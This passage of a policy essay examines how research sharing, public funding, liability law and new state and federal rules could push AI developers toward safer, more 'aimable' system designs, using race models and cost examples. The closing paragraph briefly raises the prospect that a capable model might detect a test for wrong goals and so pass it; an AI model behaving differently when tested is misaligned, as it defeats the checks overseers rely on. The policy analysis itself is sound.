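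Sharing research would also reduce the incentive to race. In Gan's model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would benefit too. A company that invents a more aimable design has a better reason to publish it than it has to publish capability findings, because the design reduces the risk from rivals only if they adopt it.

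### Public money

Governments and charities can pay for designs that companies won't develop. The money Canada and Germany have promised LawZero is a large sum for a research group, but it may not cover developing even one leading general-purpose system, and a competitor needs to develop them repeatedly. ARIA has decided to stop paying for its own machine learning and build tools for other people's models instead, which may be a more realistic use of public money.

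Funding a careful developer can also backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rivals is often harmful. The 2013 race model helps explain why. Suppose a careful team has a capability of 0.3, the leader has 0.6, and both consider losing as bad as a disaster. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.3 without falling behind. If a grant raises the careful team's capability to 0.5, the gap narrows to 0.1, and the leader cuts its safety level to 0.1 to stay ahead.

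Under many conditions, subsidising the less careful developer is safer than subsidising the more careful one, because the careful one won't cut as many corners to keep up. Few governments would want to defend this policy publicly. The result can change if one developer is much more careful than the rest, depending on how each developer's behaviour contributes to the total risk. Public funding is less likely to provoke rivals if it pays for something everyone can use, such as chips that handle sparse networks well or standard tests for wrong goals.

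### Liability and law

Liability would make companies pay for harm to outsiders, which the market mostly lets them ignore. It works best for harms that a company can afford. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 billion. A company that could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt has an expected liability of only $5 billion, so it has a twentieth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. Compulsory insurance would help with medium-sized harms, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion.

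Liability could affect architecture more directly. In many US states, a plaintiff who claims a product's design is defective must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Courts have not settled how far such rules apply to AI systems. If they do apply, a victim would struggle to win unless an aimable design performed nearly as well as the standard one. A working system with such a design could therefore put legal pressure on the whole industry, even if few customers bought it.

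In September 2026, the lead sponsors of three of the state laws on frontier AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). California already requires published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

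Disclosure and audit duties like these leave the choice of architecture to the company. They might still influence it, for instance if an auditor refused to approve a model whose reasoning nobody could read. The fines alone are too small to matter. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, while a design that needed 10% more compute would add $30 million to the cost of a $300 million training run.

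Federal policy is harder to assess. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had no plans to publish its voluntary framework for vetting frontier models before release. Only selected companies know the details, so outsiders can't tell whether the framework covers design. The government has already used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and Nolan reports that it delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. In OpenAI's case, at least, officials were responding to the model's capabilities rather than its design.

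A stricter law could approve certain architectures or set a standard that any architecture must meet. Approval would be easy to enforce but might lock in a poor design, much as early naval contracts favoured one type of reactor. A standard would let developers look for better designs, but it would need an agreed test for wrong goals, and a capable model might detect the test.
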